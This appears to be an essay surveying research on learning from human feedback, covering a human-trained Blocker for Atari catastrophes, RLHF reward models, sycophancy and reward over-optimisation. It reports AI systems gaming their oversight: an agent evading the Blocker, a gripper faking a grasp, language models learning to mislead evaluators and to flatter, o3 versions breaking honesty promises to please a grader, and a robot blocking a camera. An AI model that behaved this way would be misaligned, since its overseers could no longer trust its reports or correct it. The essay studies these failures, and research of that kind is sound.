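A reinforcement learner without prior knowledge finds out that an action is harmful by trying it or something similar, so harm is hard to avoid during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent all such actions. The person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours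 at full speed.

The researchers defined a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. In *Road Runner*, the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

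An earlier version of the Blocker failed badly in *Road Runner*. Agents in this game often learn to die at a precise moment so that they can repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the unfamiliar second one. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't stop this, probably because the position looked too different from its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

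Human errors in this system can do more than waste time, partly because each blocked action also brought a penalty, which made the person's decisions part of the objective. Ordinary *Pong* gives a player no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen, and the agent learned to avoid it only because a person objected. The person can also miss a catastrophic action, which does harm directly, or block an action by mistake, which can rule out the best policy.

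When Saunders and colleagues kept the penalty but no longer blocked the agent's actions, catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In *Pong*, the cause seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that was still learning attempted about one catastrophe every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and the random choice of actions. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

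The labour may be a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where *t* is the time needed to judge one action, ρ is the number of actions the person has to watch for each attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In *Pong*, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to around 100,000. Supervising an already careful agent from the start would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or almost a year of eight-hour days without a break. A more efficient learner can make this worse, because it soon stops providing examples of what the Blocker has to prevent. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the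 researchers estimated at least a year.

These catastrophes were also relatively easy to prevent, because a player could avoid each one at the last moment. A supervisor can't save a car that is already going too fast to stop. Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on the person only when the agent approaches dangerous or unfamiliar situations, but the system would then have to detect every new danger.

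More recent robotics work also tries to reduce how much people have to watch the robot. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that people generally still have to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction. It trains a second agent alongside the robot to decide when to step in, correct the robot and hand back control, though a person can still take over if needed. This saves labour, but the person still has to notice when the second agent misses something, as the Blocker did in *Road Runner*.

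## Feedback that defines the objective

Keeping people's feedback out of the objective protects a learner from mistakes in that feedback only if somebody can write down the right task reward. Nobody has a formula for a graceful backflip, though almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Using feedback to define the objective lets designers train for such goals, but it also makes people's mistakes part of the objective.

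### Learning a goal from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw a task reward. The agents' information about the goal came from a loop:

1. The agent acts, and a neural network called the *reward model* scores every step. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
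2. The program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps.
4. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the program asks about that.

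People judge whole clips, not single steps. If clips in which a robot leans back tend to win, the network can account for this by scoring the steps where it leans back higher. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the plain formula gives a choice a 90% probability, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%, and it can't exceed 95% however large the gap in scores. This limits how much one mistaken answer on an obvious pair can distort the scores.

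"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than a similar one trained on the game's score, because people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. Their answers defined the goal and also rewarded partial progress, which makes a goal easier to find.

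The method also worked for goals without an existing reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and it produced a less elegant backflip. In *Enduro*, another agent learned to drive level with other cars, although the game's score favours passing them.

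OpenAI also described a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and preferred what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

As with the hovering mug, people's mistake became part of the objective instead of just wasting attempts, so more training would have perfected the fake grasp. But people can also correct an objective based on their judgements, as they did once they could see depth. Human comparisons could likewise have replaced the points that rewarded OpenAI's racing boat for circling in a lagoon.

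### What has changed since 2017

By 2026, the method is best known for its use in training language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard version. A language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a reference copy. Written out, the objective is

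$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\hat r(x,y)\,] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* is the response and r̂ is the learned score. The KL divergence measures how much the policy's response probabilities differ from those of the reference copy. A larger β weakens the penalty and so allows more optimisation.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit the comparisons. For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, developers can replace people's judgements with automatic tests. Researchers also use large reward models in place of people, which lets them study hundreds of thousands of comparisons rather than the 900 in the backflip experiment.

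### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited feedback would not determine a unique reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains undetermined if people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If people compare whole episodes, adding a potential-based shaping reward with the same potential for every starting state shifts every episode's return equally, so no comparison can reveal it. This ambiguity is harmless because such a reward never changes the best policies.

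The answers also don't cover events that cannot happen during training. If a kitchen robot's arm can't reach the top cupboard, no clip shows it sweeping the glasses out of there. The reward model could score that event −100 or +100 without contradicting any answer. The score doesn't matter while the arm stays the same length, but if engineers fit a longer arm and reuse the reward model, the score may determine whether the robot breaks the glasses.

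A reward learned from demonstrations can fail after a smaller change. Suppose that when the robot pushes a mug across a gap, the mug is equally likely to land on the shelf or the floor. A push is then worth 0.5 on average whether the reward is 1 for the shelf and 0 for the floor, or the reverse. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. But if a better gripper gets the mug onto the shelf 90% of the time, a push is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second.

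Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whenever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, the demonstrations place no limit on its average reward there. Comparisons avoid this particular problem because people can watch clips of the mug landing in each place and say which they prefer.

People's inconsistency makes comparisons more informative. Suppose people always prefer a full shelf to a half-full one, and a half-full one to an empty one. Those answers fit scores of 3, 2 and 0, but they also fit 3, 1 and 0. The difference matters for an action with equal chances of leaving the shelf full or empty. That action is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than a guaranteed half-full shelf only if the middle score is 1. If people sometimes choose the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close in value, their error rates show the size of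 each gap. But this works only if the assumed formula relating errors to gaps is right, and Skalse and colleagues note that people's real behaviour is unlikely to match such a model perfectly.

### From judgements to behaviour

Designers who rely on learned rewards for safety need more than a reward model that fits the answers. They need all of the following to be true:

- People's judgements track what they value.
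- The reward model extends those judgements correctly to behaviour that nobody has judged.
- Optimisation stops before it reaches behaviour that the reward model scores badly wrong.
- The learner cannot profit from influencing the judge.
- The trained policy pursues what training rewarded.

These conditions can fail separately. A reward model that predicts biased judges perfectly reproduces their bias. Even with a correct reward, a policy may learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward in training, like the agent that ran past the coin.

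### Judges who prefer agreement

A language model is *sycophantic* if it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for the learned preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

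Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can magnify such a preference. Under the objective with the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr̂) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a language model originally agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 1 point higher than every correction. With β = 1, the rate of agreement becomes

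$$\frac{0.3\,e}{0.3\,e + 0.7} \approx 54\%$$

With β = 2, it becomes 76%. A model that never agreed with the mistake would stay at 0%, because it would have no agreement to magnify.

The reward model can favour corrections even when people usually prefer agreement, because a few errors that people strongly reject can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the result depends on the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correction. Suppose people prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 1% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward model favours corrections overall.

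Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

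Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, however. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from those trained only to predict text to finished chatbots. When a question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the earliest versions shifted towards B. They shifted further when a professor made the claim than when an unreliable stranger did.

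The models' tendency to give up correct answers when a user objected had a different origin. It began when developers trained them to copy example answers, before any training on preferences. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the earliest versions mostly kept their correct answers, while all the later versions gave them up more often. Preference training reduced this tendency in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in OLMo 2. The tests used multiple-choice questions and mostly small models, so results may differ in longer conversations with larger models.

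Designers can also correct a known bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would return the rate of agreement to 30%. The correction needs a program that detects agreement reliably, and a language model trained against that program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Optimising past the evidence

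A reward model is trained on only a small sample of behaviour, and training the policy can move it away from that sample. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned part of the goal, and maximising that part produced behaviour that people had not judged. Asking for comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this.

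Language models can exploit similar gaps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

Measuring how far optimisation can safely go would take an impractical number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised against those and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from where it started. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, their formula for the gain in gold score is

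$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(a/b). By this formula, a policy that goes about 2.7 times as far as the peak loses everything it gained, even though the learned reward may still be rising.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. The same formula accurately described how response quality, as judged by GPT-4, changed with distance.

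More feedback lets designers optimise further, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about log *M*, a larger *K* brings no further benefit and risks making the results worse. They tested the dependence on *M* with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, log *M* rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. By this rule, 500 times as much feedback justifies about twice as much divergence and raises the gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The square-root formula fitted their results closely, though a plain logarithm sometimes did as well.

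Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model as the judge. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated its judgments as the truth, so both studies show how far a learned reward can depart from the judge, but not how far the judge departs from what people value. More comparisons can fix random errors and gaps in the data, but they will only reproduce raters' shared preference for answers that agree with them more accurately. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

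### Answers that persuade

Under potential-based shaping, the kitchen robot gained no net reward over an episode by hiding the pieces of the broken plate. When approval is the objective, a robot keeps the reward it gets for creating a false impression. The gripper got its reward like this without any plan to deceive, because training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the same problem in question answering and programming. The researchers trained language models on an imperfect reward and, for comparison, on a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Rewarding correctness led the models to give more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, these models' explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure.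 The imperfect reward raised both approval and how often people accepted wrong answers much more, because the models had partly learned to persuade.

Collecting more comparisons fixes this only if people can see the mistake. They could see that the *Pong* agent wasn't scoring. But the fake grasp looked real from the original camera view, so people would have kept approving it however many comparisons they made. The white lines worked because they gave people new information. For a long computer program, the equivalent might be a set of tests or more time to check the code.

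### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a trained policy need not have the training objective as its own goal. His argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make actions more likely when they lead to reward. On this view, reward shapes the policy's habits, and the policy's goals depend on which habits reward strengthens.

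Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's ways of recognising, picking up and throwing away rubbish. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it should, because its training has strengthened decisions about rubbish rather than about obtaining reward. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about pressing buttons instead.

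Turner argues that selecting policies with high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people pursue many other things. Proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward don't show that training must produce reward-seeking policies either, because they assume that the learner tries every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

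*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this argument. In a simulation with a finite set of actions, traits that correlated with reward became more common during training, even though the reward function did not depend on them.

If Turner is right, a policy won't necessarily adopt the goal implied by people's feedback, whether that feedback is correct or mistaken, so designers can't infer a policy's goals from its reward function. The feedback still counts as a specification, because it still determines which behaviour the training objective ranks highest.

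Some replies question how widely the argument applies. The writer Gwern considers reward the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum. A robot that follows a finished Q-learning table, for example, chooses the action with the highest estimated return. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* instead argues that training alone may not distinguish between pursuing reward for its own sake, following a collection of habits and pursuing some unrelated long-term goal, because all three can lead to behaviour that earns high reward.

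Variety in training may favor reward-seeking over narrower habits. A habit that helps with rubbish is of little use in writing poems, but working out what earns reward helps with both. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, and also acknowledged that language models, which learn from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, might behave differently from the robot in the example. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking can dominate after training, even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough.

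The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest.

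In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, when the grader's supposed preferences about programming style conflicted with those of users or developers, the later versions also tended to side with the grader more than the earlier ones did.

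These results count against any general claim that policies ignore the reward process, but they don't refute Turner's narrower claim that reward is unlikely to become a policy's main goal in itself. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, which can't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The grader was also automated, so the results may not fully apply to training on human judgements.

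If a policy learns to follow the grader's preferences, better feedback may improve its behaviour only where it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a policy can look identical to one that shares its developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. More training examples may not separate the two, because a policy that predicts the grader correctly will earn high reward on those as well.

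## When feedback is read as the wrong kind of signal

A person presses "good" as a robot turns towards its charging dock. Before a program can learn from the press, its designers have to decide what it means. It could mean that the turn earned a point and the robot should collect as many points as possible, or that turning was the right next step and the robot should now continue with the task. If the designers choose the wrong reading, even accurate feedback can train the wrong behaviour.

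### Praise for doing better than before

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people always give the same feedback for the same action. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They knew beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels ranged from an electric shock to treats.

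Each dog behaved as described on its first two walks. On the third, every dog took the detour. People praised the detour if it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. Feedback on the first step of that walk averaged +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

The standard measure for such judgements is *advantage*. Suppose a robot at a junction can earn 5 by turning left and 4 by turning right, if it acts as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of an action, in the sense used here, compares it with the best one available:

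$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Q\* is the value of the action, and V\* is the value of the best action in that state. Turning left has an advantage of 0, and turning right has an advantage of −1.

MacGlashan and colleagues instead compare an action with what the learner usually does. Suppose turning left earns a robot 5. If the robot turns right 90% of the time, it earns 4.1 on average, so turning left scores +0.9. Once it turns left 90% of the time, the average is 4.9 and the same turn scores only +0.1. Praise that follows this measure fades as the learner improves. Human praise does tend to fade during training, though MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainers may simply get tired.

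Suppose the robot has a third option, going straight on into a puddle, which is worth only 1. Turning right then scores +3 for a robot that always drives into the puddle and −1 for one that always turns left, so the same action can earn praise or punishment. The dog experiment fits this pattern only partly. Participants punished a dog that repeated its usual detour, although it was doing no worse than before and should have scored about 0. They may have been comparing the detour with the best route as well as with the dog's past behaviour.

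Praise can discourage the behavior it was meant to reinforce if the learning algorithm interprets it as the wrong kind of signal. TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's ratings, treats each rating as a measurement of how good the action is. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They rewarded staying with many rapid button presses, then trained the forward movement. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this with one press, and the robot drove forward. One press was a lower rating than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving forward.

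The COACH algorithm treats feedback as an action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour, so any positive feedback makes the action more likely. One of its developers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three of them.

### Reward as a message

Trainers may also expect the learner to interpret their feedback as a message rather than treat it as reward to maximize. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns of feedback that make sense only as a message. For example, if an owner gives a dog a biscuit for each step towards the house, a dog that understands the message goes inside, while a dog that only wants biscuits walks back and forth along the path to earn more.

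In one experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single steps, each by a different virtual dog. The dogs had to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The researchers also asked the participants whether a dog would prefer mixed treatment, such as two scoldings and three praises, to no treatment. Based on these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that created at least one loop a dog would benefit from walking forever. Many tended to reward any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

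The type of reward made little difference. Of 40 people, 36 created such loops when the scale offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when it offered only scolding and praise.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people stop rewarding a loop once they see a learner exploit it. They had 180 people train learning programs over ten simulated days. Some programs maximised total feedback, while others used feedback to infer which actions the teacher considered correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the programs that inferred correct actions consistently went into the house. The programs that maximised feedback stayed outside to collect more praise, and their teachers did not reduce praise more than the other teachers did. Simulated teachers who rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes could train every program in the same time, which shows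 that the task was feasible.

Another experiment gave weaker support. After a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, people praised it less, and the one loop that Ho and colleagues tested no longer earned a total clearly above zero. But individual steps still earned praise, so other loops may still have earned a positive total. Sarin, Ho and colleagues later found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that only communicates disapproval to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

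### Looping for praise

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same problem while deciding how much a learner should discount future reward. They looked back at 46 people who had trained agents to play *Tetris* or drive a car up a hill. All but one had given more positive than negative reward, including eight whose *Tetris* agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

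With so much praise, some loop of actions will probably earn a positive total reward. A trainer would then have to reward arrival very heavily to make it worth more than repeating the loop, as with the bonus for each step nearer in the corridor.

Knox and Stone fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 hill-driving trainers and used its predictions as the reward for new agents. The agents got the worst possible result under all 19 models with no discounting (γ = 1) and under 18 with γ = 0.99. Agents generally collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task.

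The trainers had taught agents that considered only the next rating, and may have adapted to them. In a second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore set the discount factor γ before training began and had 42 people train agents in a maze. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward.

Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, solves the looping problem. But a robot trained this way learns which way to turn without learning its destination. If it learned the goal, it could find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one when something blocks the usual route.

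Knox and Stone's later paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), made far-sighted learning work by treating the task as continuing after the agent reached the goal. Reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise, so the agent had less incentive to loop. The problem returned when the agent updated its estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones, as agents in complex environments would probably have to do.

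### When comparisons record advantage

Comparisons raise the same problem as ratings. Reward model training usually assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best ones.

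Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the dock. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the dock, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so if people judge clips by total reward, as is usually assumed, they will choose at random. But the second clip has a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If people judge by regret, they will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Earlier research by Knox and others found that regret described people's choices better than total reward did.

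A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore still applies, with each step's advantage in place of its reward, and the fitting procedure is the same. If people judge by regret, the network's scores approximate advantages, even if the designers call them rewards.

Using exact advantages as rewards would do no harm. In every state, the best action scores 0 and worse actions score less, so no policy can earn a total above 0, and only policies that always take a best action reach it. These policies are also best under the reward behind people's judgements, and they remain best whatever discount factor the new training uses.

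Advantage is also an ideally shaped reward. With the potential that Ng and colleagues recommended, the true value of each state, the task reward *r* becomes

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which on average equals Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), the advantage. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, Q-learning learned faster from exact advantages than from the original reward. It also learned faster from approximate advantages fitted to 100,000 artificial comparisons.

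### How small errors create loops

A fitted network only approximates advantage, and comparisons between clips of the same length cannot reveal a constant added to every step's score.

In the corridor, a step towards the dock has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Scores of 1.5 and −0.5 would explain the comparisons equally well. But with those scores as rewards, a robot gains 1 each time it steps away and back. If it doesn't discount later rewards, its best policy is to do this forever.

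Scores that are too low have the opposite effect. For example, a network might give a patrol robot −0.5 for every correct step, when the score should be 0 and the robot should never stop. Driving down a stairwell would end the episode with one score of −10.5. Any patrol longer than 21 steps would have a lower total score, so the robot's best policy is to end the episode, if necessary by driving down the stairs.

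More generally, when moves have predictable results and the learner doesn't discount, it does best never to finish if any loop has a positive total, and to finish if every loop has a negative total. The designers can avoid both problems by having the robot always take the action with the highest score, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 90 small grid worlds. Across 1,080 runs, they varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the answers contained random errors. Both methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, they could predict which method did better from the highest total score around any loop and whether the best policy for the real task eventually stopped. In the remaining two, both methods were close to optimal. A program generated all the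 answers according to regret, so these runs show the effects of the mistake but not how often people's answers lead to it.

One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after an episode ends, with a score of 0 for each additional step. A constant error then matters, because it changes the scores of real steps but not those after the end. In the experiments, this moved the score of the best action in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Many earlier studies avoided the problem by giving every episode the same length, so the agent could not finish early or late.

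### What chatbot training may have learned

Developers usually train chatbots to maximise the score of each response without counting the scores of later turns, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response can affect the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues suggest that developers may have been learning advantage instead. An advantage already accounts for later consequences, so choosing the response with the highest immediate score is correct.

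Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately but leads to a better answer, so a rater who thinks ahead may prefer it to a guess. A chatbot trained to maximise the immediate score would then ask the question. The training code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. However, Knox and colleagues did not test how chatbot raters choose, and a rater who considers only the response on the screen would not be giving advantages.

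They warn against treating the usual assumption as safe just because it often works. Even when clips continued past the end of an episode, the learned scores frequently made agents seek or avoid ending it. A chatbot trained to maximize the sum of such scores over a whole conversation could learn to prolong it or cut it short for no good reason.

Comparisons based on regret define the objective, since different answers would change which behaviour is best. But they resemble guidance, because they show which step to take towards a goal without stating the goal. Designers who mistake the resulting scores for the goal may reuse them where they no longer apply. If somebody blocks the left passage at the junction, a robot using the old scores of 0 for left and −1 for right will still turn left. A robot with a reward for reaching the dock could work out that it should now turn right.

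### Training people to fit the formula

Designers could look for a formula that describes people better or ask people to answer the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with a delivery game. The vehicle lost 1 point per move and earned 1 point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes.

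Showing people each route's total reward or regret moved their answers towards whichever number they saw. This is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the reward function that the comparisons are used to learn. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, in groups of ten. When other participants had to apply the lesson to a different game, only the training in total reward carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring.

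Changing the question is much easier. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards total reward. Asking which showed "better decision-making" produced a smaller shift towards regret that was not significant. In a game with random outcomes, a question designed to encourage a third way of judging significantly moved people towards regret instead.

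Most of these changes improved the learned rewards, but closer agreement with the formula didn't guarantee improvement. People trained to judge by total reward did so more consistently, yet the reward functions learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because answers based on total reward leave much of the reward function undetermined.

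One objection is that this approach changes the person to suit the algorithm. In 2012, Knox and Stone argued that designers should choose a discount factor that fits people's feedback, not expect people to adapt to the designers' choice, though they acknowledged that trainers can adapt to some extent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves.

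That distinction is easy to maintain in the delivery game, where the researchers set the values and could check the learned reward against them. Nobody has a known set of values to check against for a real chatbot. A question about immediate outcomes might lead raters to ignore something they care about, and the designers would see only that the answers were more consistent. But leaving the wording alone doesn't avoid the problem, because raters also have to interpret "prefer". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their judgements when they believed they were training a system.

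Designers could instead collect separate answers to different questions. Someone judging by total reward prefers winning a lottery to losing it, while someone judging by regret considers buying the ticket a mistake. If each answer were labeled with the question it addressed, an algorithm could learn from both kinds of answer.

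## Step-by-step approval: one signal in either role

A learner that counts only the next rating, as TAMER does, gains nothing by looping to collect later praise. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps that training credits to the current action. But shortening it can also turn the same feedback from an aid to exploration into a definition of the objective.

### How the horizon decides

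Suppose an overseer gives every state a potential Φ, and the designers add it to the task reward in the usual shaping form. If training adds up the next *h* steps, the potentials in between cancel, as in the invariance proof, and a course of action scores

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_h + \gamma^h\,\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for every course of action. If the horizon reaches the end of the episode, Φ(s_h) is zero, so the courses differ only in task reward. A shorter horizon leaves γʰΦ(s_h) in the score. With a horizon of one step, the learner picks the action with the highest r + γΦ(s′), and if no action earns an immediate reward, the choice depends only on Φ.

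For example, designers want a robot to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The task reward is 1 per box, so the robot can earn 2 by first blocking the camera with a spare box and then pushing both in. The overseer assigns a potential of 0.9 to the starting position, 1 to the position after a push towards the hole, and 0.2 to the position after blocking the camera. The end of the episode has a potential of 0, and γ is 1.

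| First action | Score for the first step | Score for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.1 |
| Block the camera | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | 2 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.1 |

Full-horizon training compares the totals, so the robot learns to block the camera, which has the same advantage of 1 as it does without shaping. One-step training compares only the first-step scores, so the robot learns to push the box.

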